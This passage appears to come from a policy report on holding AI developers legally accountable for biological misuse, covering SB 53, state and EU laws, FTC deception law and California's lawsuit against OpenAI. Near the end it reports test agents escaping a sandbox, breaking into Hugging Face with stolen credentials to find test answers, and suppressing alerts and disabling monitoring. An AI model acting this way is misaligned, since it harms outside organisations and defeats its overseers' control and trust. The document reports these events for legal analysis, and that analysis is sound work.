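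| Immune evasion by viruses related to smallpox | Did not block it | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour |
| A catalog of venom molecules and a tool for optimizing them | Largely let it proceed | Help developing the catalog and the tool |
| Computer-based redesign of toxins | Largely let it proceed | Help with research and progress reports |

The researchers were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. It banned the accounts mainly because the users had evaded its regional restrictions.

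The two toxin cases are the most useful for judging a developer's promise. Anthropic said its classifier let the work proceed "by design", because the classifier was meant to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. The safeguard was running as described, and Claude still helped with research that could have produced something harmful. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had reason to trust.

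Anthropic judged its own model in all five cases, and outsiders cannot check its estimates without the conversation transcripts. In ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it uncomfortable for AI companies to have to decide what counts as safe without democratic oversight. After an attack, investigators would want independent biologists to read the transcripts.

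### Would the attacker have managed without it?

Even useful advice may have made no difference to the outcome. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that AI's share of the damage would depend on how much it helped the attacker and on what the attacker would have done otherwise.

The closest thing to a real test so far is a case in India, where police in Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician whom they accused of trying to extract ricin, a lethal toxin, for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, according to public reports, the doctor had asked for information already online. Google said it had too little information to comment. OpenAI's response does not establish whether the AI tools made a difference, but a physician is better placed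 than most people to find and understand such information, so it is more plausible that this suspect could have managed without them.

The best public evidence about novices comes from the randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

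The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of it reached each intermediate step in nearly every case. In an additional analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

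The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

If the 1.4 estimate (1.42, more precisely) is right and AI never turns a success into a failure, then of every 142 attackers who succeed with AI, about 100 would have succeeded without it. The chance that any one of them owed the success to AI is therefore 42 out of 142, or about 30%. In general, the chance is (R − 1)/R, where R is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and it exceeds 50% only when R is above 2. At the top of the estimated range it would be 62%, and at an R of 1 or below no successes would be attributed to AI. The trial therefore cannot establish whether AI would probably have made the difference, even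 for a typical novice.

The attacker may not have been typical, either. A developer's lawyer could point out that five people completed the core tasks using only the internet, but that does not show that the attacker could have done so. If the attacker's notebook recorded months of failure that ended after a conversation with the chatbot, it would be better evidence about this case than any average. An attacker would also have had to obtain the fully equipped laboratory and materials that the trial supplied, but could have asked others for help and studied between sessions, which the trial's participants could not do.

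Models have also changed since then. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in the final weeks. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That judgment is another reason for caution about applying the trial's results to later models, although it concerns capable groups and so does not contradict a trial of novices. The trial's researchers also warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

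A model can also matter by saving time. GAO found that the information in its attack plans was not new, but the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Without the model, an attacker capable of eventually succeeding might have given up or attracted police attention during that time. Investigators should therefore ask whether the attacker would have succeeded by the same date without the model, as well as whether they would have succeeded at all.

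Investigators also need to decide whether "without it" means without any AI or only without that model. The attacker might have struggled without any AI and yet done just as well with a competitor's chatbot. In the first of Anthropic's five cases, the platform's developer arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. A company could argue that its model made no difference because a rival's would have given the same answer. But the rival could argue the same. If investigators accepted both arguments, they would conclude that neither model mattered, even if the attacker could not have succeeded without at least one of them. How much weight a court would give this argument is a separate legal question.

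### Telling Developer A from Developer B

Suppose the attacker who killed 9 people used a chatbot for four months. If the company is Developer A, its deployment records should show that the classifier was on during every conversation and that staff reviewed its alerts as the company had said they would. The attacker's successful requests would then have got past a working classifier or fallen outside what it was meant to catch. If the company is Developer B, investigators might find a change in the settings after which alerts suddenly stopped, or a queue of unopened alerts. It also matters which product the attacker used, since Anthropic's classifiers were running for ordinary customers while they were off for contractors.

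Developer B could still argue that its failure made no difference. Suppose the classifier it had switched off had the same 84% catch rate as OpenAI's slower classifier for ChatGPT Agent. If the attacker received three dangerous answers, and the classifier had an independent 16% chance of missing each one, the chance of it missing all three would be about 0.4%. But the misses are probably not independent, since a jailbreak that works once is likely to work again. Investigators could get a better answer by running the attacker's actual conversations through the classifier as it was before B switched it off. If it blocked the answers that the attacker went on to use, B's argument would be very weak.

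Developer A's good records would not show that its model was harmless. The attacker might have relied on it heavily for work that the safeguards were never designed to stop, as the scientists in Anthropic's toxin cases did. A would then have kept its promise even though its model contributed to 9 deaths, while B might have broken its promise without its chatbot teaching the attacker anything useful. If the company has kept neither the settings nor the conversations, investigators may be unable to tell whether its case is like A's or B's.

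## Testing the developer against its own published framework

Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal. California changed this for the largest AI developers with SB 53, which lets each company write its own safety framework but requires it to follow what it wrote. If investigators find that a developer's safeguards did not match what it promised, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules with much larger fines.

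### What SB 53 requires

The act covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

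A large frontier developer's framework must cover its frontier models and describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The company decides what to say about each. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

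The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count toward the 50-person threshold, although some summaries of the law mention only deaths. In a biological case, the model must be giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

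When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The act does not define "materially", so a court would have to decide how important a statement must be to count.

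The ban on false statements has an exception for any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely believed that a classifier was on, but had no good reason to think so, would meet only the first. The codified text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not extend the exception to the duty to comply with the framework.

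Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
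- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a classifier that was off for 100 days might be one violation or many. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act gives victims no new claim because it does not create liability for harm that AI systems cause, according to Kumayama, Levi and colleagues in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. They add that more general California laws, including the False Advertising Law, may still apply to what a company publishes.

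Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue their company themselves if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. This exclusion could matter in a case like Anthropic's failure to run its classifiers on contractor platforms.

### The imagined incident

The attack killed 9 people and seriously injured 31, a total of 40 casualties, but the act requires more than 50. The $700 million cost is also below the act's $1 billion threshold. The amount that qualifies may be even lower, because only property damage or loss counts under the act, and some of the $700 million might be medical bills or lost business.

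The act defines catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, so the developer's duties to publish a framework, follow it and describe it truthfully applied before the attack and do not depend on whether the harm reached these figures. The number of casualties mainly affects whether the developer has to report the incident.

The attorney general could argue that even the reporting requirement applied. It covers harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the risk arguably materialized when someone released a weapon capable of killing hundreds, even though luck kept the casualties to 40. The developer would reply that the risk in question is one of more than 50 casualties, which did not happen. That reading fits the words better, but it would not help the developer if the attacker had used stolen weights, since a single injury makes that kind of incident reportable.

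The table assumes that all four companies are large frontier developers and that the attacker's chatbot ran on a frontier model.

| Developer | With 40 casualties | With 60 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| A, whose safeguards ran as described | Probably no violation | Must report the incident |
| B, whose safeguards did not | Probably failed to comply with its framework; may have made a false statement | Must also report the incident |
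| C, which declared nothing | Failed to publish a framework or risk summaries | Must also report the incident |
| D, which weakened its promise | No violation if it published the change and a justification in time | Must report the incident |

Developer B's liability depends largely on where it promised the classifier. If the framework promised a classifier on every product, B failed to comply with the framework, and its managers' honest belief that the classifier was on would be no defense. If B described the classifier only in a system card, the attorney general would probably have to show that the description was materially false or misleading. B could argue that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, though a queue of unopened alerts would make that argument difficult.

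Anthropic's contractor lapse, which overlapped with SB 53's first months, shows how hard it could be to judge reasonableness. If California challenged the company's February 2026 statement about its real-time classifiers, Anthropic could say it had not yet discovered the gap, and the state could ask why nobody had checked the contractor platforms first. Anthropic might also say that the act's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, which is roughly what the contractors were doing. But that would not excuse a misleading statement about how the company managed catastrophic risk.

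Developer A has much less to fear, unless the attorney general found internal tests that contradicted its public claims.

Developer C's missing framework and missing risk summaries might count as separate violations. If its revenue was below $500 million, however, C did not need a framework. It would still have had to publish a basic report on its model, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this penalty.

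The act helps Developer D because it lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it sets no test that the justification must pass. D's position would be weaker if it released its model during those 30 days while the old framework was still on its website. The attorney general could argue that D had to follow the framework the public could read, or that leaving it up was misleading. D would answer that the act gave it 30 days to publish the change.

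If the attack still killed 9 people but seriously injured 51, the 60 casualties would exceed the act's threshold. The developer would then have to report it if the model had given expert-level help that materially contributed to the harm and was not available in similar form elsewhere. Investigators might take months to settle those questions, but the developer has only 15 days to report after discovering the incident. The developer could also dispute the date of discovery, because in an outbreak the number of people seriously ill might take weeks to pass 50, and it might not yet have read the attacker's conversations.

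The extra 20 casualties would not make A's or D's conduct a violation. The attorney general might seek a larger penalty from B because of them, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the maximum would still be $1 million per violation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation to test how SB 53 applies to an unclear framework was about cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

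The framework required extra safeguards for models with High cybersecurity abilities, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or acting in similar ways. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and its experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests.

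Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release, and pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

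The group's strongest argument is about timing. A company that explains its framework only when it releases a model can pick the explanation that suits that model. If OpenAI's explanation amounted to a material change to the framework, the company also had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. But penalizing a company for following one of two reasonable readings of an unclear sentence would be harsh, and OpenAI disclosed its reading publicly. Courts must interpret SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which would help the attorney general, but the act has no rule on who should get the benefit of the doubt when a framework is unclear.

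A biological case could easily involve the same kind of dispute. Suppose Developer B had promised classifiers on all "deployed" models, and the attacker used a trial version that B had opened to a few thousand testers. B could say it had not deployed that version, and the attorney general would need to know how B had used "deployed" elsewhere in its framework.

### Models below the compute threshold

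SB 53 may not apply to the model the attacker used, however capable it was, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

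Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one of its models exceeded the threshold. But the act requires a framework and incident reports only for frontier models, though it encourages incident reports about others. If Developer B's chatbot ran on a smaller model, the attorney general might be unable to penalize B for switching off its classifier, even if the model was among the best in the world at biology.

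The attorney general could still argue that promises about smaller models are enforceable, because a company's framework may cover all its models, whatever their size, and SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The company would respond that the law's definition of a framework concerns catastrophic risk, which in turn concerns frontier models, so any promises about smaller models remained voluntary. The whistleblower protections are broader and cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so an employee could safely report a problem that the attorney general might not be able to penalize.

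Outsiders would also struggle to find out whether a model is covered. The act does not list training compute among the facts a company must publish about a new model, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of it for Claude models had typically been too high. Investigators would therefore have to ask the developer for the figure.

Soon after the act passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could bring risky models below the threshold. It gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below the threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reported a concern that companies would deliberately stay just below the compute or revenue threshold. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better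 algorithms, which suggests that companies could also fall below the compute threshold without intending to.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Legislators removed that power, so closing the gap would require a new law.

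### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both use California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. An attack with 40 casualties would also fall below the casualty threshold in those states, and their laws would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a regularly updated safety framework as one of four measures that recur in American and international rules.

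| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, as a presumption |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 10 days for a death, under the code of practice |
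| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later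 ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

The amended law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In the 60-casualty version of the attack, a developer that had read the most damaging conversations could not delay the start of the 72 hours until investigators finished. The law gives victims no right to sue under it, and it says that a developer may still argue that someone else, such as the attacker, was responsible for the harm.

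Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. It is the first in the country to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Within 30 days of receiving the findings, the developer must post a summary and a redacted report.

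An audit like this might have revealed Developer B's missing classifier before the attack, because the auditor could have compared B's framework with its deployment records. However, an audit done before B switched the classifier off would have found nothing wrong. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, but not whether its safeguards are good enough.

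The European rules could apply to the imagined attack more easily. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of such models must report serious incidents, and a single death can make an incident serious. If the attack took place in Europe, the 9 deaths would meet that part of the definition, though the developer might dispute whether a criminal's misuse of a working model counts as an incident or malfunction of the system.

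The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to write a framework and follow it, much as California's SB 53 does. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the Act, while the penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million.

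### Whether these laws reward vague frameworks

Suppose two companies leave a biological classifier off for a month. One had promised to run it on every product and review each alert within 24 hours. The other had promised "safeguards appropriate to the risk". The first has clearly violated its framework, while the second can argue that its remaining safeguards were appropriate. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second company's wording, even though the public learns less from it.

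SB 53 does little to discourage this. It requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also highlighted that word in its summary. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor. In his account, a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it, and it can change the plan when it needs to.

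Compliance is also hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the act has no systematic way to verify what companies say, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum to $1 million in response to opposition.

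The fullest defense of the law's design is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written primarily by Scott Singer, with contributors including Marta Ziosi. It argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good detailed rules now, but that waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. It supports letting companies design their own protections while public bodies check their claims, because this uses the companies' expertise and produces evidence for later laws. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements the law. Some of the report's writers now have a direct interest in the outcome, since one has joined Anthropic and another works at the state office that receives incident reports.

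This is a good argument for starting with flexible rules, but vague frameworks would undermine it because they produce little evidence and give public bodies little to check. The report accepts that California needs better ways to evaluate AI systems and that SB 53 should not be treated as final.

The attorney general may already have some power to demand detailed frameworks. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and the attorney general could argue that a framework promising only appropriate safeguards does not comply, because it would barely describe how the company sets its thresholds or chooses its protections. The argument would be weaker against a framework that covered all ten subjects in general terms than against an almost empty one.

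The fines are also too small to explain much vagueness on their own. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Its lawyers would probably worry more that customers, investors or victims could use a specific promise against it in other lawsuits, and weakening SB 53 would not remove that worry.

New York and Illinois each address part of the problem. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, which gives its attorney general a better basis for rejecting a vague framework. Illinois adds an annual audit, but the auditor will have little to test if the framework is vague. From 2028, a large developer operating in both states will need both a framework detailed enough for New York and the annual audit Illinois requires. If it publishes one framework for the whole country, the Illinois auditor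 will check the more detailed promises that New York required.

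## Bringing a deception claim as a regulator or attorney general

SB 53 may not cover a model trained with too little computing power, and its ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk. Ordinary consumer protection law has neither limit. It applies to what almost any company tells the people who buy or use its products, and regulators have applied it to broken promises about computer security for more than twenty years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' versions.

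### The federal test for deception

Federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC explained how it identifies deception in a 1983 policy statement, which it still uses. It works through three steps:

1. It identifies a representation or an omission. A representation can be express, such as "we screen every conversation", or one that the overall impression implies. An omission counts if leaving out a fact made the rest misleading.
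2. It asks whether this was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as hospital purchasing managers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would have understood it.
3. It asks whether the point was material, meaning important enough to affect the consumer's decision about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually claims about safety too, though the company can offer evidence against this.

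The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and the federal test has no exception like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developer B could therefore have deceived its customers even if its managers believed that the classifier was on.

Nor does the FTC have to show that the deception caused the attack, because the claim was already false before anyone was hurt.

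### Broken promises about data security

The closest precedents involve companies that promised to protect personal information. The companies in the table settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations against them.

| Company and year | What it told users | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Strong security protected the information in its Passport sign-in service | Its security was not good enough to support the claim | 20-year order with regular outside assessments |
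| Twitter, 2010 | It protected nonpublic information from unauthorized access | Weak controls twice let intruders take administrative control | 20-year order; $150 million penalty in 2022 for a later violation |
| Uber, 2017 | It closely monitored employees' access to customers' data | It had stopped using its automated monitoring system | 20-year order with regular audits |
| Zoom, 2020 | Its meetings had end-to-end encryption | Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to meetings | Order requiring a security program |

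Uber's case is the closest to Developer B's. After news reports that Uber employees were looking up customers' trips, the company said in November 2014 that its specialists would monitor such access on an ongoing basis. It built a system to do this but, according to the FTC, stopped using it less than a year later and then rarely monitored access for more than nine months. B's queue of unopened alerts would support much the same allegation.

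The FTC can act before any harm occurs, as it did against Microsoft without having found a breach of Passport. But in 2014 it said that it expected reasonable security, not perfect security, and that a breach alone does not show that a company broke the law. That position would help Developer A.

### What the FTC can obtain

For a first offense, the FTC usually obtains an order and little or no money. The order typically lasts 20 years, bans further misrepresentations and requires outside assessments. If the company violates it, the penalty can exceed $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order.

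The FTC used to get refunds for consumers by going straight to federal court. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the FTC had relied on did not allow this. To get refunds in an ordinary deception case, the FTC must now first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Knowingly advertising a classifier that was switched off might meet that standard, but an honest mistake about a classifier probably would not.

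An order also has to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a reasonable security program without specifying clearly what the company had to do. An order against B would need details such as which products must run the classifier and how soon staff must review an alert. Models change quickly, so some of those details could be obsolete long before the 20 years were up.

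### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

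The FTC had begun the investigation that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). It sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them.

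The document demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With those documents, the FTC could compare what each company told customers with what it did. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. As of early December 2026, the FTC had not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

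### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity practices. In a press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta had announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to his office's earlier release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

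The case centers on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of what happened next. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

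About 700 AI agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant its own customers' data.

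KQED explained that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in because the incident caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and because the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Bonta used two older laws instead.

**Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" has a broad meaning here: the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company intended this. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public with several assurances:

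- that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products
- that it monitored its models robustly
- that its sandboxes were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage
- that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight.

The state contrasts these assurances with evidence of what it says was happening inside the company. It alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were private, breaking them would not in itself be deceptive, but it could help show that a public assurance was false.

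OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reported. Whether it misled anyone by leaving out more than 50 depends partly on how it presented the 27. A list that looked complete would be much more misleading than one described as a selection. The state also points to OpenAI's October report that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

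A **public nuisance** interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The state's claim does not depend on any promise. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves from it.

California has used nuisance law against manufacturers before. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they, or companies they had taken over, had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Other courts have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make because it ran the models itself.

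Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

That penalty is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but violations can add up quickly when a company repeats a claim to many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

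OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may persuade a judge to issue fewer new orders against OpenAI. Neither they nor the point about other developers rebuts the claim that its earlier assurances were false. If the problem was common knowledge in the industry, the state may find it easier to argue that the attack was foreseeable.

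The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI treated the investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

### What OpenAI had already promised California

OpenAI had also made commitments directly to Bonta. It signed an agreement with the attorney general's office, which supervises charities in California, while restructuring its for-profit business in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the new company, and OpenAI agreed that its decisions about safety and security would put those concerns ahead of financial ones. The foundation's safety committee kept its power to stop a model's release, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, gained the right to observe the company's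 board meetings.

A month earlier, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce that requirement, according to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

The November complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. But after a biological incident, the agreement could be very useful to California. The state would not need to show that any customer cared about the promise, because OpenAI made it to the state. Investigators could ask whether the safety committee knew about a gap in the biological safeguards, and whether anyone overruled it for financial reasons. The agreement does not guarantee that every classifier will work, though, so if the committee had reviewed the safeguards carefully and approved them, an attack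 would not show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

### Other state cases

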